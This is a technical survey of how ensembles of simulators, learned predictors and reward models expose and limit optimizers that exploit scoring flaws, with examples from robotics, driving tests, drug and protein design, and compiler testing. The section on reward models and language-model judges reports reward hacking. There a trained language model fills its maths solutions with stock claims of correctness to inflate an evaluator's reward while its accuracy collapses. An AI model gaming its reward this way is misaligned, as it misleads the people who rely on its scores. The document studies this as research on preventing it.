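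The team trained on 14 movements in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and kept a fourth simulator, MuJoCo, for testing. An attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives success rates in per cent. The final MuJoCo figure is calculated from the gains that Lei and colleagues report.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
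|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4 | 72 | 12 |
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32 | 50 |
| IsaacSim | 14 | 96 | 4 |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| All three | 93 | 100 | 56 |

The paper's main result is that controllers trained in all three simulators scored 52.8 percentage points higher in MuJoCo than those trained only in IsaacSim, the weakest of the three, but only 6.4 points higher than those trained only in IsaacGym. Adding a simulator doesn't always help. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave 10 per cent in MuJoCo, slightly less than Genesis alone.

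The effect was more dramatic for one movement, which the paper calls Kobe. Controllers trained in IsaacSim and IsaacGym succeeded in 10 per cent of MuJoCo attempts. Adding Genesis raised the rate to 100 per cent. Randomizing physical quantities such as friction within IsaacGym or IsaacSim alone, the usual way to make a controller robust, also gave 10 per cent.

These simulators are related, so the improvement can't be credited simply to adding a third independent one. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both come from Nvidia and run on its PhysX engine. Genesis resembles MuJoCo. Its documentation page *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes its method for enforcing contacts and joints as "very similar" to MuJoCo's. Adding Genesis therefore brought MuJoCo-like contact physics into the training, and MuJoCo was no longer an unrelated test. The comparison for this movement has no controller trained in Genesis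 alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from that resemblance and how much from the variety of simulators.

The resemblance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Over all 14 movements, controllers trained only in Genesis succeeded in MuJoCo 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those trained only in IsaacGym. Controllers also transferred badly between the two Nvidia simulators, even though the two share an engine. Checking which engine each simulator uses can reveal a risk of shared errors, but it doesn't measure them. Simulators with unrelated code can also leave out the same things. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that most robot simulators treat the robot's parts as perfectly rigid and that few model the battery.

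Lei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for mixing simulators. Let Tᵢ be simulator i's rule for what happens next, given the robot's state and its action. A mixture of simulators follows the rule

T = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + wₙTₙ,

where the weights are positive or zero and add up to one. The difference between a controller's simulated and real performance is at most a constant times Δ, the largest distance between the simulated and real outcomes in any situation. Suppose one simulator is exact when the robot stands and 2 centimetres off when it lands, and a second is exact when the robot lands and 2 centimetres off when it stands. Each has a Δ of 2, but an equal mixture has a Δ of 1. If both are 2 centimetres off when the robot lands, the mixture's Δ is still 2.

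The proof assumes that some mixture of simulators is closer to reality than the best single simulator, and that the mixture uses the best possible weights. Choosing those weights requires data from the real robot. The theorem also describes a mixture that can switch simulators at every step, whereas each simulated robot in PolySim stays in one simulator. The theorem gives a condition under which mixing should help, but it doesn't establish that these three simulators meet that condition.

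Training in the simulators one after another worked much worse than training in all of them together. In a comparison on five movements, the controller succeeded less often in MuJoCo after sequential training than after training in a single simulator, apparently because it lost what it had learned in the earlier simulators.

The team also ran PolySim controllers on a real G1 and reports that all of them worked without further training. These controllers had also trained with randomized physical quantities. The paper gives no success counts for the robot and no comparison with controllers trained in a single simulator, so the benefit of mixing simulators was measured only in simulation.

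### Searching for failures that several simulators confirm

Engineers who test driver-assistance software can use an optimizer to search for roads on which the software fails. Because the optimizer is rewarded for finding failures, it can exploit a fault in the simulator by finding a road where the car leaves its lane only because of that fault. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a 70-metre road with three curves on which the same software left the lane in the simulators BeamNG and Donkey but stayed within it in Udacity.

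Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two of these simulators during the search. A road consists of five segments, each with an angle and a length. For each road x, the algorithm records

F(x) = (f₁, f₂, f_d, f_a).

The first two entries measure how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in each simulator, f_d is the difference between them, and f_a is the distance from x to roads already in an archive. The search favours roads that produce large, similar deviations in the two simulators and differ from those already in the archive.

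The algorithm starts with 20 random roads, ranks them by Pareto dominance, and recombines and mutates the better ones. It replaces some of the dominated roads with new random ones to keep the search varied. When the time runs out, after six hours in most experiments, it returns the roads on which the car strayed by more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

Sorokin and colleagues then checked a sample of these roads in the simulator that the search had not used. They ran each road five times, because a driving simulator can give different results on identical runs, and called a failure valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70 per cent of the MuJoCo-free driving failures that MultiSim found were valid.

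None of the three driving simulators runs on MuJoCo. BeamNG has its own soft-body physics, while Udacity and Donkey are both built on the Unity game engine. The comparable figure was 65 per cent for digital siblings, an earlier method by Biagiola and colleagues, and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. Digital siblings runs a separate search in each of two simulators, replays each search's roads in the other simulator, and keeps the failures that occur in both. Because the searches are separate, it can spend much of its time refining roads that fail in only one simulator.

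"Valid" here means that the car failed in all three simulators, and nobody tested a physical car on these roads. The team gave the simulators the same scenery, an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather. Any unrealistic feature common to all three could cause a "valid" failure that would never happen on a real road.

Part of the gap between 70 and 47 per cent also comes from how the comparison works. A road from a single-simulator search has failed once and must fail in two more simulators, while a road from MultiSim has already failed in two and needs only one more. The number of valid failures found in the same time is a fairer measure, and MultiSim's advantage on it is less consistent. For DAVE-2, one of the three lane-keeping systems in the study, the best pair of simulators found about as many as a single simulator did, so the second simulator mainly saved engineers from false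 alarms. For TCP, another of the three, BeamNG with Udacity found significantly more than Udacity or Donkey alone.

The averages also don't show how widely the pairs differed. BeamNG with Donkey had a valid rate of 99 per cent for DAVE-2 but only about 26 per cent for TCP. Both sets of failures were checked in Udacity, which is not fully independent of Donkey because both use Unity. The shared engine can't explain the 99 per cent by itself, because the same overlap existed when the DAVE-2 failures from BeamNG with Udacity were checked in Donkey, and only 55 per cent of those were confirmed.

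Sorokin and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree about it. The training data came from ten earlier searches, five of which looked for disagreements. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. MultiSim then skipped any road with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70 per cent.

| System | Valid failures per search, without and with classifier | Valid rate, without and with classifier |
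|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 and 25.3 | 98.5% and 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 and 15.8 | 98.1% and 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 and 8.3 | 25.9% and 44.3% |

Nearly all the benefit was for TCP, which had lost the most time to disagreements. For DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads the car handled and the roads where it failed, so skipping them also means testing fewer borderline cases.

### What the extra simulators cost

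If the simulators run one after another, their running times add up. Boeing found that two engines took 1.8 times the computation of one, and five took about 4.5 times. If they run in parallel, the slowest determines the running time. A training step in PolySim took 5.0 seconds with all three simulators, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for IsaacGym alone. Running simulators in parallel also requires more hardware, sometimes of different kinds. Sorokin and colleagues needed a second computer because BeamNG ran only on Windows and Udacity would not run on their Windows machine.

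Translating a design from one simulator to another can introduce errors. Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*, a guide to moving robot tasks between engines, warns that the same friction coefficient does not give the same grip in PhysX and in a version of MuJoCo. PhysX also suppresses bounces below about half a metre per second by default, while the MuJoCo version has no such threshold. The same robot description can therefore produce a robot that walks in one engine and slips in the other. Engineers usually have to retune the settings, but if they tune until the engines agree, they may also remove the differences that would have exposed an exploit.

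A poor simulator can also make the search reject good designs. Boeing's rule gave a score of zero to any gait that made the robot fall in even one engine, including when that engine was wrong. In one multiple-simulator run, the best scores rose in three engines while falling in the fourth. Boeing could not tell whether the fourth engine was wrong or the other three shared a mistake, and notes that only tests on the real robot could show which.

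## Ensembles of learned predictors

The simulators in the previous section compute motion from physical equations. For many molecules and proteins, no set of equations is both accurate and fast enough to guide a search, so researchers fit a predictor to past experiments and use its output as the score. The predictor's errors tend to grow as designs become less similar to those in its training data, and an optimizer moves toward such designs because designs with record scores are rare among past experiments.

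Researchers often fit several predictors and compare their scores. The scores nearly coincide where data are dense but diverge where data are sparse, because each predictor fills the gaps differently. A wide spread is therefore a sign that the scores may be unreliable.

### Subtracting a multiple of the spread

A search can act on this warning by scoring each design x by its lower confidence bound,

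L(x) = m(x) − k·s(x),

where m is the mean of the members' predictions, s is their standard deviation, and k sets how cautious the search is. The "mean minus spread" rule in the previous section is the case k = 1. With k = 0 the search ignores disagreement, and with a very large k it hardly leaves the designs that the data already cover.

If the error of m on each design is normal with standard deviation s, then k = 1.64 gives a 95 per cent chance that one design, chosen in advance, is at least as good as its bound. A search needs a larger k because it compares many designs and favours those whose bounds are too high. The chance that at least one of K designs falls short of its bound is at most K times the chance for a single design. For 10,000 designs, k must be about 4.4 to keep this upper limit below 5 per cent. The spread is only an estimate. In an ensemble of four, it varies by roughly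 40 per cent by chance, and the optimizer will favour designs on which the four predictors happen to agree.

Adding members makes the estimate of the spread steadier but doesn't reveal errors that they all share. Suppose the true quality of a part x millimetres thick is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 for a 5 mm part and falls to zero at 10 mm. Each member of the ensemble is a straight line fitted to its own 30 measurements, evenly spaced between 0 and 2 mm, with noise of standard deviation σ = 1. The predictions of such lines have a standard deviation of

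s(x) = σ·√(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of measurements, the xᵢ are their thicknesses and x̄ is the average thickness. This comes to 0.18 in the middle of the data and 2.8 at 10 mm, so the spread does grow with distance. But the average line is about 8x + 0.6, which predicts 81 for the worthless 10 mm part. Even with k = 4.4 its bound is about 68, and the search selects it. Only a k above about 26 would stop the bound from rising with thickness.

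If the members are parabolas fitted to the same data, they can follow the true curve. Their mean prediction at 10 mm is then correct and their spread is about 46, so the bound drops to about −200 and the search avoids 10 mm. The spread depends on the shapes the members can take as well as on the distance from the data.

### How the members can differ

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the same fitting procedure with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values and other random choices. Members can also differ in training data, architecture (the mathematical form of the model), or pretraining (the broad training large models get before developers fit them to a particular task).

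| What differs | What members usually still share | Errors that disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Data, architecture and pretraining | Accidents of fitting |
| Training data | Architecture and the source of the data | Accidents of which examples each member received |
| Architecture | Data | Limits of one mathematical form, as with the straight lines |
| Pretraining | Data for the final task | Errors carried over from the broad training |

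### Control classifiers in a search for drugs

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether molecules that score well under one classifier also score well under others that chemists would normally treat as interchangeable. Each classifier predicted whether a molecule is active against a particular protein. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and described it in detail.

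Renz and colleagues used three public datasets, each with 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. They split each dataset into two random halves and trained three random forests. A forest's score for a molecule is the share of its decision trees that classify the molecule as active.

| Classifier | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | First half | Guides the search |
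| Seed control | First half, with another random seed | Scores the molecules without guiding the search |
| Data control | Second half | Scores the molecules without guiding the search |

Three optimizers then searched for molecules with high optimization scores. One recombined and mutated molecular graphs, one was a neural network that writes molecules as text, and one moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of molecules. The optimization score rose with all three. Both control scores ended up lower than the optimization score, and sometimes fell as it rose. The summary *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* notes that the data control score lagged further behind than the seed control score.

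Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizers were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data, and they advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. However, the data control uses up molecules that could have made the optimization classifier more accurate.

Langevin and colleagues tested whether the gap existed before any search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates, and scored these molecules with all three classifiers. For the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the data control scores already differed from the optimization scores by about 0.3 on average. In the dataset for the protein EGFR, molecules with optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. The gap between the optimization and seed control scores did not widen in the same way as the optimization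 score rose.

They then calculated the control scores to expect during a search if the classifiers kept the same relationship they had on the held-out molecules. The actual control scores never fell below the expected 95 per cent range, so the gap between the classifiers could explain the whole effect.

This mostly changes the explanation, since a chemist who trusted the optimization score would still have been misled. The optimizers may not have found any special flaw. Even without a search, selecting the molecules that one classifier rates highest also selects for its errors. Langevin and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out exploitation, and with so few active molecules, a modest amount could have gone unnoticed.

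The gap largely disappeared when they built classifiers that agreed better from the start. For one protein, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For another, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorize single molecules. They also started the searches from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample of a large chemical database. That kept the starting point close to the training data, so the better classifiers may not fully explain the smaller gap.

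Even when all three scores agreed, some molecules were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All the classifiers used the same coarse list of molecular fragments, and none was trained to predict whether a molecule is stable or possible to make. In these experiments, changing the seed revealed little of the problem, while changing the data revealed a large gap, but only in the one property that the classifiers predicted.

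### Checking designed proteins with a second predictor

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, for example to block a receptor. To design one, researchers use structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predict a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence and estimate how accurate the prediction is. A design gets a high score if the predictor places it against the target with high estimated accuracy.

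Wicky and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, first optimized sequences directly against AlphaFold2. They suspected that the failed designs were overfitted, with confident predictions but unrealistic physical properties. They kept the predicted shapes and used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each one. They then used AlphaFold2 only to check these sequences, whereas the original search had run it hundreds of times per design.

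BindCraft, a widely used design program, optimizes binders against the version of AlphaFold2 for protein complexes, then checks them with the version for single proteins, which was not trained on complexes (*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, 2026). Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, report that between 10 and 100 per cent of designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Those rates are for the whole program, so they don't show how much the check helped.

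Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025) tested such a check in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*. Their program mutated peptides, or short protein chains, for 1,000 rounds to improve a score from AlphaFold2, then scored them again with the version for complexes. For each length from 8 to 20 amino acids, they made one peptide with good scores from both versions and one with a good score only from the first. Five of the 13 peptides with two good scores bound the target, an enzyme called ribonuclease, at micromolar concentrations or lower, compared with two of the other 13.

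That is 2.5 times the success rate, but if the second score had no bearing on binding, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 19 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues argue that two networks trained on different data are unlikely to produce the same wrong solution. In their test, though, eight of the 13 peptides with two good scores did not bind that strongly. The second version also gave some real binders bad scores. At a length of 14, the peptide it scored badly bound well and the one it scored well did not.

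Larger datasets support the idea that a second predictor adds information. ByteDance Seed's *PXDesign* (2025) reanalysed 95 designs for each of five targets. All the designs had passed an AlphaFold2 filter before laboratory testing. When the team ranked them again with its own predictor, Protenix, the top 10 or 15 had a higher success rate than the full set on all five targets. Protenix could therefore distinguish among designs that AlphaFold2 had passed, but the comparison doesn't establish that its top-ranked designs succeeded more often than AlphaFold2's own would have.

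Requiring several predictors to agree also discards good designs. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a large set of laboratory-tested designs made with physics-based methods and not filtered with AlphaFold. It selected the 1 per cent of designs with the highest confidence from each of several predictors. These selections contained largely different true binders, and the share of binders found fell sharply as more predictors had to agree. A laboratory that can test only 30 designs may accept this loss if agreement removes false binders faster than true ones. If good designs are scarce, it may do better to test the top few from each predictor.

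### Which scores predicted binding

Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets. They predicted every complex again with two AlphaFold2 set-ups, AlphaFold3 and the open-source predictor Boltz-1, and calculated more than 200 features for each design. They compared scores by average precision, which takes the share of designs that bound among those ranked down to each true binder, and averages those shares. If the binders are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of binders.

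The best single scores described the interface between the two proteins. AlphaFold3 estimates the error in the position of each part of one protein relative to each part of the other. The ipSAE score uses only the pairs with small estimated errors, whereas the older ipAE averages over all pairs. Average precision was 1.4 times as high with AlphaFold3's ipSAE as with ipAE. Adding physical measures, such as how closely the two surfaces fit together and the calculated binding energy per unit of buried surface, improved the predictions further. These measures come from geometry and an energy formula, so they can reveal errors that a learned confidence score does not.

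*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested newer predictors on 3,532 of these designs, 391 of which had bound. The combined score averages the predictors' ipSAE values after putting them on a common scale within each target, much as Boeing did with scores from physics engines.

| Score | Average precision, averaged over 13 targets |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 0.55 |
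| ESMFold2 | 0.61 |
| ESMFold2-Fast | 0.62 |
| ESMFold2, ESMFold2-Fast and Protenix v2 combined | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement over AlphaFold3 came from using a better single predictor. Combining three predictors improved on the best one by 0.04 (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.07). Two of the three are versions of the same model, which may have limited the gain.

The combined score then guided a large laboratory experiment. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed binders with no human input into the design decisions. They chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs, repeatedly improved their candidates against the predictors and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing their rankings. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound. The rate was 49 per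 cent among the designs ranked first.

The score was still informative after this optimization, with an average precision of 0.52 on the delivered designs, compared with 0.31 for a random order. An ensemble of seven predictors from outside the ranking score reached 0.57. The search may have partly exploited the three predictors it optimized against, but there are other explanations for the difference. Filtering on those three leaves only designs with similar scores, which makes them harder to rank, and seven predictors may beat three anyway. The language models were also allowed to use some of the seven as substitutes during the search.

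The failures are clearer evidence of shared error. None of the 90 designs for the bacterial maltose-binding protein bound it, and only three of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein. The median scores for these targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 for the growth factor VEGF-A, which 54 of 90 designs bound. Averaging three predictors helped rank designs within a target, but it gave almost no warning that nearly all the designs for a target would fail.

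The predictors also share much of their training data. AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix all learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Liu and colleagues class Protenix, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 as AlphaFold3-style models, so predictors from different developers may have similar architectures. Some protein models also learn from another model's output. *The Application of Machine Learning on Antibody Discovery and Optimization* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained its binder generator AlphaProteo partly on AlphaFold predictions, a practice that can pass on AlphaFold's errors.

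Models with a different kind of pretraining may therefore be more useful additions to an ensemble than another structure predictor. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) found that features from models trained on natural proteins were associated with successful binding and expression in ways that structural scores did not capture. The associations varied with context and come from a reanalysis of existing data, so they still need to be tested on new designs.

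### Reward models and language-model judges

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train against a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Here the answers are the designs, and the training process is the optimizer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) scored answers by the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, and its mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, more cautious rules reduced exploitation, and they worked best with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

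Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with separate pretraining made better ensembles than models that shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed of the final training stage. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploitation, because all the members made similar errors on some answers.

More recent results with seed ensembles are similar. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained four small reward models with different seeds and tested how often they picked the more helpful of two answers. A single model was right 44.6 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The ensembles scored between 54.6 and 55.0 per cent under all three of Coste's rules, so penalizing disagreement made almost no difference on this test. Fu and Xue judged exploitation during training with a larger reward model fitted to the same human preferences, so this measure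 could miss errors that come from those preferences.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a much more diverse ensemble. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to solve school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock claims that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer many times.

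The team then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The evaluators come from different developers, so they differ in pretraining and not just in random seed. The averaged reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

One evaluator that gives undeserved high probabilities is unlikely to explain this, because averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.31. Rentschler and Roberts found that training had produced stock patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. A later section covers how often separately built language models make the same mistakes.

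Giving the evaluator a few correct answers did more to prevent the collapse than adding three evaluators. In further runs, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems. The model being trained did not see these answers, so it had no direct way to tell which problems a persuasive wrong solution would fail on. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run with answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly with answers for 1 per cent.

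## Searching for designs on which simulators disagree

An ensemble reveals disagreement only on the designs that a search visits. An engineer can instead have the optimizer look for plausible designs on which two simulators differ as much as possible. At least one simulator must be wrong about each such design, and finding out which one before the real search begins lets the engineer fix flaws that an optimizer might otherwise exploit. Sorokin and colleagues ran a few such searches to train MultiSim's classifier, but the method is also useful on its own.

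### The objective and the loop

For simulators A and B, the search maximizes

D(x) = |A(x) − B(x)| / σ(x), over designs x in P,

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the measurement error in a physical test of x, and P is the set of plausible designs. Dividing by σ keeps the search away from differences that are too small for a test to detect. Without P, the optimizer would soon propose a beam a kilometre long or a robot whose hand starts inside the floor.

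Engineers can define P, the set of designs to search, by limits on size, load and material, by distance from existing designs, or by score. To look for exploits of simulator A, the search maximizes A(x) − B(x) over designs that score higher in A than the best known design. A search using A alone might return any of the designs found this way, but they score much lower in B.

When the search returns a design, the engineer first checks that both simulators received the same one, because an error in converting units or friction settings also produces a large difference. The engineer then finds out which simulator is wrong, using a hand calculation, a conservation law, a finer mesh, a third simulator or a physical test, and corrects the cause of the error rather than tuning the faulty simulator to match the other. If nobody knows how to fix it, the engineer adds a constraint that keeps later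 design searches out of the region, which also excludes any good designs there. The engineer repeats the process until the largest remaining difference is too small to affect the choice of design.

### A worked example with two drag formulas

Suppose a small motor pulls a bead through thick oil. Simulator A computes the drag as 2v and simulator B as 2v + 0.1v², with the speed v in centimetres per second and the drag in millinewtons. The numbers are invented, but real drag is also nearly proportional to speed for a slow bead and rises more steeply for a faster one.

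| Speed | Drag in A | Drag in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

Past tests went only up to 1 cm/s and used a force gauge with an error of 0.5, so they could not distinguish between the formulas. The motor pulls with 12 millinewtons, which gives a top speed of 6 cm/s in A and 4.8 cm/s in B. If B is right, an optimizer that uses A will overrate fast designs.

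The difference is largest at 20 cm/s, but the motor can't reach that speed under either formula, so P stops at 6 cm/s. The best single test is to tow the bead at 6 cm/s, where the two predictions are 7.2 gauge errors apart. A reading near 12 counts against B, a reading near 15.6 counts against A, and a reading of 20 counts against both.

This assumes that the factor of 2 in formula A is fixed. If engineers can refit it, a reading of 15.6 no longer refutes A, because a factor of 2.6 fits the reading exactly. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for such cases in 1975, which Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, set out. A "design" in their title is a plan of tests. The engineer assumes that one formula is right and chooses the tests so that even the best refit of the other formula misses by as much as possible. If B is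 right, the plan should maximize

min over a of Σ wᵢ·[2vᵢ + 0.1vᵢ² − a·vᵢ]²,

where wᵢ is the share of tests at speed vᵢ and a is the refitted factor. Leaving aside the old tests, which fix the factor only loosely, the best plan puts 71 per cent of the tests at about 2.5 cm/s and 29 per cent at 6 cm/s. The best refit of A then has a factor of 2.5, and its drag is 0.6 too high at the lower speed and 0.6 too low at the higher one. Splitting the tests evenly between 5 and 6 cm/s, where the original formulas differ most, would take about five times as many tests to separate them equally well.

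Dette and colleagues made a similar comparison using 48 noisy measurements of a cubic curve, with a straight line as the rival model. When the cubic term was strong, a standard statistical test rejected the line 90 per cent of the time under the optimal plan and 64 per cent of the time with evenly spaced measurements. When the cubic term was weak, the figures were 10 and 9 per cent, so a good plan can't make up for a difference that is small compared with the noise. The best plan also depends on which model the engineer assumes to be right, and it can work badly under the other assumption.

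### Programs that should agree exactly

Software engineers look for disagreements on a much larger scale. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how a team at the computer maker Digital tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. A generator wrote random programs, several compilers translated each one, and the team compared the results. If they differed, at least one compiler might have a bug. The team therefore didn't have to work out the right answer to every test, which is the most laborious part of testing.

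Random text mostly tests a compiler's error messages, so the team built generators that produced increasingly realistic programs. Some differences were still false alarms, because the C standard leaves certain results open and two compilers can differ without either being wrong. Developers also objected to bug reports based on strange programs. McKeeman quotes a typical reply, "Nobody would do that", and concedes that such complaints have a substantial basis. The most realistic generators therefore started from a partly written model program and filled in the rest at random.

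Csmith, a later generator described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), deals with the false alarms by generating only C programs that have a single correct result. It was built to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and not to depend on 52 kinds that the standard leaves unspecified. Each program prints a number that summarizes its final state. If the number differs from the majority when the program is built with one compiler, that compiler is probably at fault. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler it tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

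Majority voting worked well here. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suspect this is because most of the bugs are in the stages that rework a program's internal form, which differs greatly between compilers. They acknowledge that they would have missed any error all the compilers made.

Simulators are harder to compare than compilers. Compilers share a specification, and their outputs either match or don't, but two sound simulators with different time steps will give slightly different numbers, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. A majority vote among simulators is also less reliable, because they often leave out the same things.

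### Holding one model's prediction fixed

Vision researchers developed another version of the search to compare models of human perception. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes a search in which the optimizer holds one model's prediction constant and finds two images, one that maximizes the other model's prediction and one that minimizes it. People then compare the two images. If they see a clear difference, this refutes the model that rated the images as equal.

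Their simplest example is the contrast of a bright square on a darker background. One model takes the difference between the two brightnesses, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100 and the search starts from a square of 40 on a background of 20. With the difference held at 20, the second model's contrast is highest for a square of 30 on 10, where it is 2, and lowest for 100 on 80, where it is 0.25. The first model gives these two squares the same contrast, so a viewer who sees much more contrast in the first has refuted that model. The search then holds the second model's contrast at 1 and finds the largest and smallest differences, which gives squares of 100 on 50 and 20 on 10.

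For aircraft, the search would look for two wings with equal drag in simulator A and very different drag in simulator B. A wind tunnel test then only has to show whether one wing has clearly more drag than the other, which takes less precision than measuring each wing's drag exactly. The test can show that A is wrong, but it doesn't fully validate B, as Wang and Simoncelli point out for their models. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues extended the method to groups of models in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, for cases where researchers can measure only a few samples.

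Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that two neural networks classify differently. For an image that network A should read as a 7 and network B as a 3, the score is

min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) },

where A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to a 7 being present. The minimum is high only if both networks are confident and they contradict each other. Starting from random noise, the search adjusts the image to raise this score, and the team treated 0.75 as sufficient. A person who looks at the image can't agree with both networks, so the answer always counts against at least one of them.

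A disagreement can also count against both models. Golan and colleagues compared nine models of digit recognition and showed 30 people 720 images on which models disagreed, along with 100 ordinary ones. When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, the search often produced patterns in which people could see no digit. The networks were near-perfect on ordinary digits, so ordinary images could hardly have separated them. Golan and colleagues note that the search misses images that fool both networks in the same way, because the networks don't disagree about them.

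An unnatural image is a legitimate test for their purpose, because people can judge any picture. An engineer may be unable to build the equivalent design, or may learn only that a simulator fails where nobody intended to use it. Such a result still matters if an optimizer could reach such designs, which is a reason to define P by what the design search permits rather than by what designers usually draw.

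### Physics engines and driving simulators

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) searches automatically for bugs in physics engines, checking each engine against a law of physics instead of a second simulator. The law is that in a frictionless, non-chaotic system under fixed forces, only one starting state can lead to a given final state. The program runs the engine from a valid starting state, changes that state slightly and runs the engine again. It then uses the engine's own gradients, which give the effect of each starting value on the outcome, to adjust the change and try to make the two final states match. If they match while the starting states are still clearly different, the engine's forward simulation has broken the law. If they never match, the program flags the gradients as faulty.

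The team tested four engines (Google's Brax, Nvidia's Warp, Taichi and Nimble), each on colliding balls and one other task, such as a robot arm. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4 per cent) failed a check. The program prioritised untested states far from those that had already passed. This found 13 to 195 per cent more failures than testing in random order.

When Xiao and colleagues set a robot arm's joint angles at random, more than 70 per cent of the positions were physically impossible, for example with the hand inside a hard surface. Brax gave no warning when it simulated an arm whose palm was below the ground. To keep the inputs plausible, the team therefore started from a position it knew to be valid, applied varying forces in the simulator, and collected the states the system passed through. If the engine works correctly, all of these states are physically possible.

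The 5,932 failures are inputs, not separate bugs. The developers had fixed two bugs by publication. The team set the thresholds by hand after inspecting possible false alarms. The law holds only without friction, so the checks miss any errors in how an engine models friction. But a check against a law can catch an error that every engine makes, which a comparison between engines can't.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An optimizer varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to bring the car and pedestrian close together. A scenario counted as a safety violation if it ended in a collision or near miss and the system had not detected the pedestrian. The team ran 40 searches in each simulator, kept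 400 of the resulting scenarios from each, and replayed them in the other simulator.

| Scenarios found in | Replayed in | Violations that recurred | Scenarios with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
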